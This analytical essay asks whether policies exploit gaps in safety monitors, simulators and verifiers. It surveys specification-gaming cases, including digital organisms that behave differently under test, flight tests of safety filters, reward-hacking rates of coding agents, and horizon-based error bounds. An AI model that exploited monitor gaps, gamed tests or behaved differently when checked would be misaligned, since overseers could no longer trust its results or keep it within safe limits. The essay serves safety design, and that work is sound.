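Testing whether a policy learns to exploit dynamics that a monitor's simplified model omits would require training the policy under that monitor for a long time. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this setup, although it studies a different problem. Its policy chooses a control input and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals earn more reward because they save communication and computing.

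The monitor predicts a safety-critical quantity q, such as the tilt of a pendulum, at the end of an interval τ:

predicted q = q + τ·q̇ + ½τ²·q̈,

where q̇ is its rate of change and q̈ is its acceleration according to a linear approximation of the dynamics. If the prediction exceeds a limit, a backup controller takes over and updates at the shortest interval. The formula assumes constant acceleration and becomes less reliable as τ grows. The reward thus pushed the policy towards long intervals, where the monitor's predictions are worst.

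This caused no harm in simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simple quadrotor. The best policies' average intervals between control updates were 1.45 to 3.51 times as long as those of a conventional method based on the linear model. The policies kept the systems stable by updating quickly when a system was in danger of tipping over and waiting longer otherwise. A conventional controller that updated at the same average rate, but at fixed intervals, lost control of all three systems. When the reward for long intervals was very high, training sometimes made the intervals too long, but the monitor detected this and intervened repeatedly.

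The experiment also included a more detailed quadrotor, and the proof that the backup controller works does not hold for it. The trained policy still flew it with an average of 0.302 seconds between updates and never triggered the monitor. A fixed-rate controller with the same average interval crashed within two updates.

The policy had little to gain from a dangerous error, which probably explains the result. Its reward included a large penalty for losing control, a smaller one for each override and a bonus for stability. Haroon and colleagues conclude that long intervals are often safe even where the conventional method's linear criterion would forbid them. The policy was therefore harmlessly exploiting excessive caution in the linear analysis.

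Learned safety filters can have gaps in their coverage of the actions a task policy will take. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot that handles a bag. The network that estimates safety learns mostly from the actions of a safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. In use, the filter has to evaluate task actions such as dragging the bag along the table, few of which appear in its training data. This is a weakness in how such filters are trained rather than a recorded accident, but a policy that learns the task would reach the poorly covered actions without searching for them.

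### Flight tests

None of these cases shows a policy trained against dynamics that a deployed monitor's model omits. Such cases may still exist in road vehicles or industrial plants, which these studies do not cover. The evidence from full-size vehicles comes from aircraft, where the monitor has mostly overseen human pilots.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. Like a Simplex module, the filter simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. As the aircraft approaches the point where that manoeuvre would no longer keep it within its limits, the filter gradually mixes the backup's commands into the pilot's. The mixing parameter ranges from 0, where the pilot has full control, to 1, where the backup does.

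The team ran fourteen test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The filter had to enforce limits on acceleration, altitude and the area in which the aircraft could fly, separately and in combination. It enforced them every time, including when pilots tried to break them.

A human flew all of these tests, although Singletary and colleagues also intend the filter to supervise AI controllers. The results are good evidence that the filter can withstand a hostile pilot, but weak evidence about a trained policy. A pilot who pushes towards an altitude limit tests whether the filter enforces that limit. Fourteen scenarios give little chance to find a condition in which the model of the aircraft is wrong, whereas the Road Runner agent played 16 million frames before it found its corner.

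In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), a neural network learned to fly around a simulated spacecraft and inspect it, and small quadrotors reproduced the flight paths in the real world. In one run, the network had been trained without regard to safety, and the monitor intervened frequently to enforce speed limits. The monitor kept the network within those limits, but the inspection missed some points as a result. The network had not learned to get around the monitor's rules.

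*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) deals more directly with the difference between a monitor's model and the aircraft. The researchers designed a monitor using a simplified flight model, then tested it in a more detailed simulation of the X-62 that was based on flight data and included time delays. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the simulated aircraft towards another one, and the monitor had to prevent a collision. Such a test can show whether a simplified model is good enough for a particular manoeuvre. Testing for exploitation would require letting the network keep learning in the detailed simulation with the monitor switched on, under a reward that did not already penalize collisions.

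## Recorded cases from simulators and game environments

Researchers have recorded far more cases of policies exploiting faulty simulators than faulty monitors. Like a monitor, a simulator predicts what an action will do, but its prediction is used to score the policy rather than restrain it. In both cases, optimizing the policy can produce behaviour that looks good only because the prediction is wrong.

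A policy usually gains more from an error in a simulator than from one in a monitor. A mistake in the simulator's physics can itself produce reward, for instance by giving a robot extra speed, while a monitor's error usually just removes an obstacle, as on the wet road. A trick that depends on a simulator's error usually stops working when the policy leaves the simulator, but a policy that exploits a monitor's error does harm while the monitor is running.

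Many of the cases come from collections of anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 stories chosen from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs and robots on computers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from across machine learning. The editors picked stories that were surprising, so the collections show that such exploits happen but not how common they are.

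### Fireballs that never formed

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a version of the shooting game Doom using only a learned model of the game. In the game, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played at random, then trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. They then used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best candidates and keeps the higher-scoring variants, to search for a controller that survived as long as possible inside this world model.

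In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the learned model from firing. If a fireball began to form anyway, the agent made it disappear by moving. These movements don't have this effect in the real game, where the monsters would have kept firing at an agent that had not learned to dodge. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. Their controller also received the model's internal memory, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the predictions. A policy under a safety monitor normally gets much less information about the monitor.

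The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. They trained a controller at each temperature and tested it in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

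At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived almost the full minute in the model but did slightly worse than random play in the real game. The model's monsters failed to fire at this setting whatever the agent did, so nearly any policy would have scored well and the controller could learn nothing useful from training. The vanishing fireballs are a better example of a search finding an error in the model, because they depended on how the agent moved.

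At a temperature of 1.15, the fireballs in the model moved more erratically than real ones, and the controller beat the best published score of 820. The model still could not keep track of how many monsters there were. An inaccurate model can therefore train a good policy if its errors make the task harder, much as a monitor can be safe despite being inaccurate if it errs on the side of caution.

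### Bodies in faulty physics

In 2019 the YouTube channel Code Bullet tried to teach a simulated figure to walk. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes how the figure instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The master list that Krakovna introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* attributes this to a physics engine quirk that let one leg pass into the other and generated phantom forces. The simulation did not keep the legs solid, and it let forces between them push the whole body along. In a real robot, forces between parts of the same body cancel out, so the trick would have produced no propulsion.

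The same list includes a 2015 experiment by Jesús Higueras, in which a genetic algorithm was supposed to evolve a creature that stuck to the ceiling. The score was the creature's average height during the run. The winning creature used a bug in the physics engine to snap out of the room, which a real ceiling would have prevented.

You cannot detect this kind of failure from the score alone. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a note from the University of Tsukuba, describes a student's genetic algorithm whose scores rose and then levelled off, as they do when evolution is working. The teacher knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video of the best robot. The video showed the robot using a physics bug to fly away.

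Lehman and colleagues recount work by Nick Cheney and colleagues in which a simulated creature's shape determined how accurately the simulator modelled it. The simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, whose lowest parts sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards, and these repeated pushes, which would not occur on real ground, made them vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed the time-step calculation.

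A monitor could have the same weakness if it saved computing time by simulating apparently simple situations coarsely. A policy could then affect how large the monitor's errors were, as well as how often the policy encountered them.

Reinforcement learning agents also find errors in simulated physics. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall, so that the seekers could not use them to climb into the hiders' shelter.

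### An aircraft brake with no measured force

Feldt (1998) evolved control programs for the system that stops an aircraft after landing. On a carrier, the aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop it quickly without overstressing the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected evolution to take many generations, but near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, then checked the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero. (A number stored in 16 bits, for example, can reach 65,535 before it returns to 0.) The simulator treated zero force as no stress and gave a perfect score. In reality, a force that large could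 have wrecked the aircraft and killed the pilot.

In this case, the simulator's arithmetic worked only for forces below a certain size, a problem that ordinary landings would not have exposed. The simulator omitted nothing about aircraft, and its equations may have been right.

Feldt evolved many versions of the program, hoping they would fail in different situations so that a combination would be more reliable than any single version. In tests of 80 programs on 10,000 cases, the programs did fail in different situations, though this diversity was limited among the best performers. Such a method cannot protect against an error in the simulator that scores all the versions, because they can all exploit it.

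### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. An organism could copy itself faster by performing certain computing tasks. Ofria wanted to study how organisms withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to exclude mutations that sped up copying. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

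Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Lehman and colleagues report that Ofria had always given the organisms the same inputs in the test environment. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied faster once back in the population. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task later.

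This case is closer to a safety monitor than the others, because the test removed organisms instead of scoring them. The test relied on the assumption that an organism would copy itself at the same rate in both environments, and did not allow for the rate to depend on the inputs. The case is also good evidence of targeting, because the organisms' behaviour changed in response when Ofria changed the inputs and so, in effect, moved the test's error. The organisms resemble the policy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment that behaved well only where the supervisor looked, but nobody had designed Ofria's environment to produce this result.

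Repeating the test would have helped somewhat. If the system had tested each mutant ten times and deleted any that performed the task even once, a mutant that performed it half the time would have passed only once in 1,024 attempts. One that performed it a tenth of the time would still have passed about 35% of the time, but it would have gained much less. Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line in the main population and deleting any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This method used measurements from the real environment instead of predictions from the test environment. A safety monitor often cannot do the same, because by the time it has measured the harm, it is too late to prevent it.

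### Is the bug the real problem?

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argue that these cases are relevant outside simulators because the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction. The walker's designer made a false assumption about how the simulated physics would behave. The designer of a real traffic-routing system might likewise assume that the road network's software has no security flaws, and a capable enough agent might find one. Designers rarely write such assumptions down, because the details never occurred to them. Krakovna and colleagues expect more false assumptions as tasks become too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

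Experiments on physical circuits involve no simulator, so they can show whether optimization exploits an engineer's mistaken assumptions even without a simulator bug. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson evolved the wiring of a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did this perfectly. Thompson then disabled the parts that had no connection to the main circuit, assuming that they did nothing, and performance fell. The circuit had come to rely on subtle electromagnetic coupling between its parts, and it worked only on that particular chip and at the laboratory's temperature. The engineer's usual picture of a circuit, in which an unconnected part has no effect, was wrong.

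Thompson's circuit worked in the laboratory, but in a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, retold by Dharna and colleagues, the score itself was misleading. The goal was a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, which normally set the timing. The winning circuit scored almost perfectly, yet an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was working as a radio, using tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers, and would have lost its signal away from them. The radio signals looked stable to the scoring function because it sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds.

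Both experiments support the argument of Krakovna and colleagues, as does a case reported by Lehman and colleagues. Researchers disabled the gripper on a robot arm and expected the arm to do no more than push a box around. An evolutionary algorithm found a way to hit the box so that the impact forced the gripper open and the arm could grasp the box. The researchers had assumed that a gripper that cannot open by itself cannot hold anything.

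False assumptions persist outside simulators, but a policy won't necessarily find them. It learns to exploit a missing detail only if doing so earns reward and happens often enough during training. Thompson's algorithm had many chances to find such details because it ran for thousands of generations on the chip itself. A robot that learns only in a simulator and then stops learning can carry the simulator's errors into the real world, but it can't search there for new details to exploit.

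*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the mismatch between simulation and reality prevents some of the most exploitative behaviour in robotics, where physical feedback is also much slower than feedback from a computer. According to the essay, the risk is greater in digital systems, where the training environment can be the real one. An exploit found there keeps working after training, and the agent can test many possibilities quickly.

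In the strategy game StarCraft II, teams of agents learned to raise their rewards by running outside the area where the learning system controlled them, which let the game's own, fairly competent AI take over and win the battles. Dharna and colleagues quote Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, who had seen the rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. The researchers changed the boundary rules so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. The agents' behavior resembles that of a policy that triggers the backup controller in a Simplex system because the backup earns more reward. This habit would be harmless if the backup were safe, but it would make any error in the backup's model matter more.

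Even simulator bugs are relevant to monitors, because a monitor's model, unlike a training simulator, stays in use after the agent is deployed. If a Simplex module calculated forces with the same arithmetic as Feldt's simulator, it could compute an enormous braking force as zero and allow it.

### Repairing a world model from preferences

Researchers usually patch a simulator by hand after seeing an exploit. That doesn't work for a learned world model, which has no line of code to correct, and new training data may be expensive or dangerous to collect. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model by asking people to compare two imagined sequences of events and pick the one that looks more physically realistic. They stress that people must not be asked which sequence does the task better, because they might prefer a robot that takes a shortcut through a wall, and the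 repair would then reinforce the error.

The method adapts a standard technique for learning rewards from human preferences. Let p(σ) be the probability that the world model gives to the sequence of states σ, given the actions taken. The model's predicted chance that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ is

p(σ₀) / (p(σ₀) + p(σ₁)).

Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a person will pick the move being blocked by the wall and an 80% chance that they will pick the same move passing through it. When the person picks the blocked move, training raises the probability the model gives that outcome and lowers the probability it gives to passing through the wall.

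Each comparison carries little information. Training models from scratch this way took about a million labels to match the accuracy gained from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW needs fewer labels because it starts from a trained model and collects more comparisons for states where the model is least certain. It finds these states by training several copies of the model and checking where their predictions disagree.

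The researchers tested this on simulated mazes, using 1,600 labels for each repair. The table shows the percentage of transitions the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | Questions where copies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
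| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Targeted questions helped most in the small mazes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, targeted questions improved the model, while evenly spread ones made it worse, even with 100,000 labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that evenly spread questions can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

A program labeled each sequence by comparing it with the true dynamics. No people took part in the experiments, so the effect of human mistakes is unknown. The study measured the accuracy of the repaired models but did not test whether a planner could still exploit them. With four possible moves from each cell, a 10 × 10 maze has at most 400 transitions, so an accuracy of 97.2% could leave about 11 of them wrong. A search for the shortest route could exploit even one of these errors if it leads through a wall.

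The method targets obvious violations, such as objects passing through each other. Bhamidipaty and colleagues don't expect it to teach a model subtle physics. A person shown a car stopping in 25 metres on a wet road might see nothing wrong.

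## Does stronger optimization make a fixed monitor less safe?

Designers often improve a policy without changing its monitor. They train the policy for longer, give it a larger network or let it compare more plans, and they may expect the monitor to keep accidents as rare as before. There is a simple argument that accidents will become more common:

1. The monitor's model is wrong in some situations that the policy can reach.
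2. In some of those situations, the monitor permits a dangerous action that earns more than the safe ones.
3. The harder an algorithm searches for reward, the more of these actions it finds.
4. The monitor stays the same.

If all four premises hold, harm rises with optimization, as it does when training makes the car take the wet road every time instead of occasionally. But each premise can fail.

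### Errors within reach

The argument fails for a sound monitor, even a crude one that assumes wet-road braking on every road. But the monitor is sound only in the situations its designer thought of, and a better policy may reach others. For example, a car that learns to cross mountain passes will meet ice that it never met in town. Optimization can therefore make the first premise true even if it was false when the designer tested the monitor.

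### Errors that pay

Suppose one in every thousand plans the monitor permits is dangerous, and a planner picks the permitted plan with the highest reward. If dangerous and safe plans have the same distribution of rewards, comparing a million plans instead of ten raises the reward of the chosen plan, but the chance that it is dangerous stays at one in a thousand. That chance grows with more search only if dangerous plans are more common among the highest-reward plans. The last column below assumes that rewards are normally distributed and that dangerous plans average one standard deviation more reward than safe ones.

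| Plans compared | Chance of a dangerous choice if danger pays nothing extra | Chance if danger pays one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 7.5% |

Dangerous behavior often earns a policy more reward, because caution takes time. But this advantage can disappear when the reward already penalizes accidents, as probably happened with the touchdown robots.

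*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) tested which errors a policy exploits. It studied verifiers rather than safety monitors. Verifiers are programs that score a model's answers during training. A small language model learned to name the features of a request that explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked it. The researchers trained the model against flawed verifiers for 150 steps. They could also track its true score because they could compute the right answer exactly.

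One flawed verifier checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when only three mattered. Its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the flawed verifier gave it 0.940. Training with an exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

A second verifier rewarded any explanation that stated the right decision, regardless of the reasons given. Its scores were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.629 compared with 0.239 for the first, yet the model's true score fell only to 0.714. Nearly every answer received full marks from the start, so the model could not raise its reward by changing its answers, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

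Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a coarse verifier that could not distinguish related features, the closest thing in the study to a crude but sound monitor. They class it as harmless. Two runs with it ended at 0.844 and 0.806, against 0.838 and 0.905 with the exact verifier, so it may have done some harm, but the model still improved. The verifier that allowed padding caused damage in all ten replication runs, although the size of the damage did not replicate.

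### Capability thresholds

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provides the classic evidence that more search leads to more exploitation. The researchers trained agents in four simulated settings: traffic with some automated cars, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these settings, each paired with a true one.

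They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network by two to four orders of magnitude. They also varied how long the agent trained in Riverraid, how precisely a traffic policy could control acceleration, and how much testing for infections there was in the pandemic.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell sharply at some network size. In one case, an automated car had to join a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was short journeys, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks above a threshold size stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there. This raised the average speed because the motorway traffic flowed freely, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

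The thresholds that Pan and colleagues mark on graphs of reward against network size differ between tasks. The networks they chose as trustworthy policies for comparison range from a single layer of 4 units in one traffic task to two layers of 96 units in another. The other measures of capability gave similar but less dramatic results. Longer training in Riverraid raised both the flawed and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. Finer control of acceleration reduced the true reward and left the flawed reward about the same.

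If there is a sharp threshold, testing a monitor with a weak policy may give no warning of how it will fail against a stronger one. But four of the nine flawed rewards did not cause such damage. In one Riverraid case, larger networks flew better, which raised both the flawed reward and the true one. The experiments also concerned errors in the reward, so they show how optimization can exploit a flawed objective but leave open how often it could exploit a monitor's errors in the same way.

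For stronger optimization to make a fixed monitor less safe, the algorithm also has to respond to what the monitor permits. If Q-learning records the executed action, its value estimates don't account for the monitor, so more training does not steer it toward the monitor's errors. Policy-gradient methods in their usual setup more plausibly respond to what the monitor permits.

### Rates among current agents

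Recent data come mostly from language models that write software, where the checker is a set of automated tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,810 attempts that passed such tests. The table shows the share of passed tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, on which the model gained credit at least once by deliberately exploiting the test setup.

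| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6-Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Only the rise fits the argument. Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the fall to better alignment, because the models ran under different conditions and some may have had fewer opportunities to cheat. A model that stops cheating may also fail the task and no longer be counted, but that explains only about 7 points of Anthropic's 62-point fall.

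Other studies have mixed results. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 older models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training but learned mainly from examples afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning may increase exploitation, although the two models also differ in other ways. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less.

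*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined those features. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, and the stronger ones lost fewer points on the hidden tests. The loss grew with the size of the task. In the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although code size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse. The paper counts the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure to make a large program work.

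A more capable agent seems to be better at finding a checker's errors, but also better at earning the reward honestly, so it gains less from exploiting them. That would explain why Thaman's models with near-zero cheating rates on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. *EvilGenie* likewise cannot rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks instead of declining. The same pattern may occur with a monitor. A policy that can drive just as fast on the dry road has no reason to take the wet one, but it might take the wet road if it is running late.

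### Short horizons

The best evidence against the argument comes from policies that optimize against a learned model but hardly exploit it. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) trained policies on experience generated by a learned model. Each generated sequence started from a state the agent had visited and ran for only a few steps instead of a whole episode.

On a task with a hopping robot, the model's predicted returns closely followed the real ones. Janner and colleagues conclude that a policy might not exploit the model if the sequences the model generates are short enough. In their other tasks, the model tended to underestimate real returns, whereas exploitation would make it overestimate them. For the hopping robot, the best results came from increasing the sequence length from 1 to 15 steps during training. Sequences of 200 steps were still accurate but gave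 worse policies, and sequences of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports a similar result for a more recent planner, which adjusts its planned actions in whatever direction most increases the return predicted by a learned model. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly, even though this method seems well suited to finding the model's errors. Spieler and Behnke suggest that this is because the planner looked only 15 steps ahead and corrected its course by replanning at every step. The test covered a single task, swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, with three training runs.

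The planner also searched very little, considering five candidate plans and adjusting each once. This took 75 evaluations of the model per decision, whereas two older planners in the comparison used 120,000. With so few candidates, the selection effect should cause little exploitation. In other tests, looking further ahead or making more adjustments sometimes reduced performance, which Spieler and Behnke think may be due to errors in the model. In earlier work with real robots, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) reported in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that planners could exploit inaccuracies in a learned video model, which made their performance inconsistent.

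Theory also supports the importance of the horizon. Let H be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predictions for any action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1. A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, rearranged, limits the size of any reversal between two policies to

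H(H − 1) / (H − 1 + 1/δ).

With δ at 0.01, the limit is 0.83 out of a possible return of 10 when H is 10, and about 50 out of 100 when H is 100. This small error hardly matters over ten steps, but over a hundred it can cause a terrible policy to be ranked above a good one.

However, the horizon cannot be too short, because the monitor has to predict far enough ahead to determine whether the system can recover. If the car's monitor predicted only one second ahead, it would let the car drive at 20 m/s with 21 metres of clear road, because the car covers only 20 metres in that second. But the car needs at least 25 metres to stop. A short horizon also does not correct an error in a single step, such as the wrong braking figure.

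The number of possible plans grows with the planning horizon and the number of actions available at each step. An agent with three actions per step has about 59,000 possible ten-step plans, while one with ten actions has ten billion. The argument is therefore more convincing for an agent that makes long plans with many tools than for a thermostat with an on-off switch.

### Repairs

Another explanation for Janner and colleagues' result is that their model did not stay fixed. The method kept retraining it on data from the current policy, so when the policy began to exploit a mistaken prediction, the model soon received real data that could correct it. Designers can also repair a monitor by hand, as Saunders and colleagues did with the Blocker in Road Runner.

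Repairs can be very effective. Thaman found that simple changes to the test environment cut exploit rates by a relative 87.7% without reducing the agents' task success. But a repaired checker stays the same until the next repair, and a search can then target its remaining errors. In one of Luo and colleagues' case studies, a repair blocked the recorded shortcut, yet one of seven new attempts reached the protected information by another route. The researchers closed that route too, and no later attempt got through.

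Whether harm rises then depends on whether designers find errors faster than the policy does. The Road Runner agent took 16 million frames to reach its corner. That many frames would give designers plenty of time to fix an error on a physical robot, but very little in a fast simulator. Designers also need to notice the error, preferably before it causes an accident.

### When the monitor supplies the reward

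The argument is strongest when designers use a checker's verdict as the training signal. Every action the checker wrongly approves then earns reward by definition, so the second premise no longer depends on chance. A penalty for overrides has part of this effect, because it rewards the policy for choosing actions the monitor does not override.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses the case in which a verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. The average reward is

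p = p_G + p_H,

where p_G is the share of answers that are correct and p_H the share that are wrong but accepted. Training raises the sum and is indifferent to how it splits. If correct answers fall from 60% to 50% while accepted wrong ones rise from 5% to 25%, the reward improves from 65% to 75%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) reported this kind of divergence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to answer medical and science questions while a second model checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the checker's newly credited criteria were unanimously rejected by three stronger models.

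With a weak checker, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong checker, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and 19% and 28% in science. Before training, the weak checker wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and the strong one about 5%, but this difference was little help in predicting how far apart the results would end up.

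In this experiment, exploitation increased with longer training but not with model size. Models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started near 39% under the weak checker in medicine and rose by about 25 points. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, saw the clearest effect from model size. "Stronger optimization" can therefore refer to several changes that can have different effects, and to predict the risk, a designer has to know which one is happening.

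Few such comparisons exist for robots. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) notes that developers report how well each reward model resists exploitation, but that no shared benchmark yet compares the models on the same candidates. It also warns that training against a verifier changes the data the verifier receives, which can invalidate an earlier calibration.

### When one passage is enough

All these experiments measure averages, but for a catastrophic and irreversible accident, the relevant measure is the chance that it ever happens. Suppose the car crashes on one in every thousand trips along the wet road. Over 1,000 trips, an untrained car that takes that road a tenth of the time has about a 10% chance of crashing there at least once. A trained car that always takes it has about a 63% chance. Optimization has raised the risk sharply, even though 999 out of 1,000 trips that exploit the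 gap do no harm and earn extra reward.

This is the most worrying pattern because the policy can learn from reward to use the gap long before the first disaster. If the first use of a gap always ended in catastrophe, the policy could not learn to use it by trial and error. The Road Runner agent learned its trick by dying over and over, which is possible only in a game. A policy could still enter an immediately catastrophic gap by accident, carry over a habit from milder gaps, or choose the action because its planning model wrongly predicts a good outcome. The experiments above provide little evidence about how likely any of these is.

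Low measured violation rates are also less reassuring when a violation could be catastrophic. GPT-6 Astra had no violations on 96 tasks, a great improvement on 68%, but if the tasks were a random sample, a true rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. For a system that makes millions of decisions, even a rate of one in a million could be too high.

The small experiments support the mechanism. Policies found errors they could exploit for reward in simulators, reward functions and at least one learned monitor, and Pan and colleagues showed that behavior can change suddenly. But these results don't let us predict how much harm a given increase in capability will cause. The amount of damage differed between Arunkumar and colleagues' own replications, the thresholds in Pan and colleagues' study varied by task, and the rates for coding agents rose and then fell within a few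 model generations. A designer facing a catastrophic risk would do better to assume that a strong policy will find any gap within its reach that increases its reward, and to focus on whether such a gap exists.

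## Bounding the model's error before deployment

To show that a monitor has no dangerous gap, a designer has to put an upper limit on its model's error. The average error on test data is a poor guide to that limit, because the policy chooses where to go. Suppose engineers test the car's model on 100 emergency stops from 20 m/s, 99 of them on dry roads and one on the wet stretch. The model predicts a stopping distance of 25 metres every time. It is right about the dry stops and 25 metres short on the wet one, so its average error is 25 centimetres. If a policy always takes the wet road, the model is 25 metres short at every such stop.

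The limit therefore has to hold for every state and action that any permitted policy can reach, including policies that training hasn't produced yet, but it doesn't have to hold elsewhere. If the car cannot exceed 130 km/h, for example, the limit doesn't have to cover braking at 200 km/h. The designer uses the model to work out which states are reachable, so this argument can seem circular. To avoid the circularity, the designer can assume an error limit within some region of states, and then show that the monitor keeps the system inside that region even when the errors are as large as the limit allows.

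Test mileage has the same weakness as test stops. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infers that the vehicle's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. This is slightly generous, because a car that failed exactly that often would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time, and the 95% upper limit is about three failures per million miles. The paper warns that the inference might not hold if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. A policy in training can also change the conditions itself by choosing different roads.

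### The safe horizon

The theorem on reversals in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how strict a worst-case limit has to be. Solving it for the planning horizon gives the "safe horizon".

H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

As before, δ is the model's largest error for any state and action. It reaches 1 if any prediction has no overlap with reality. The designer chooses ε, the largest reversal they will tolerate. If the effective horizon is no longer than H, no reversal can exceed ε.

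With a worst-case error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the square root is √(0.81 + 400) ≈ 20.02, so H is about 10.6 steps. If each step lasts half a second, H is about five seconds, roughly the time the car needs to stop from 20 m/s on the wet road.

| Worst-case error δ | Safe horizon at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 steps |
| 0.1 | 1.6 steps |
| 0.01 | 3.7 steps |
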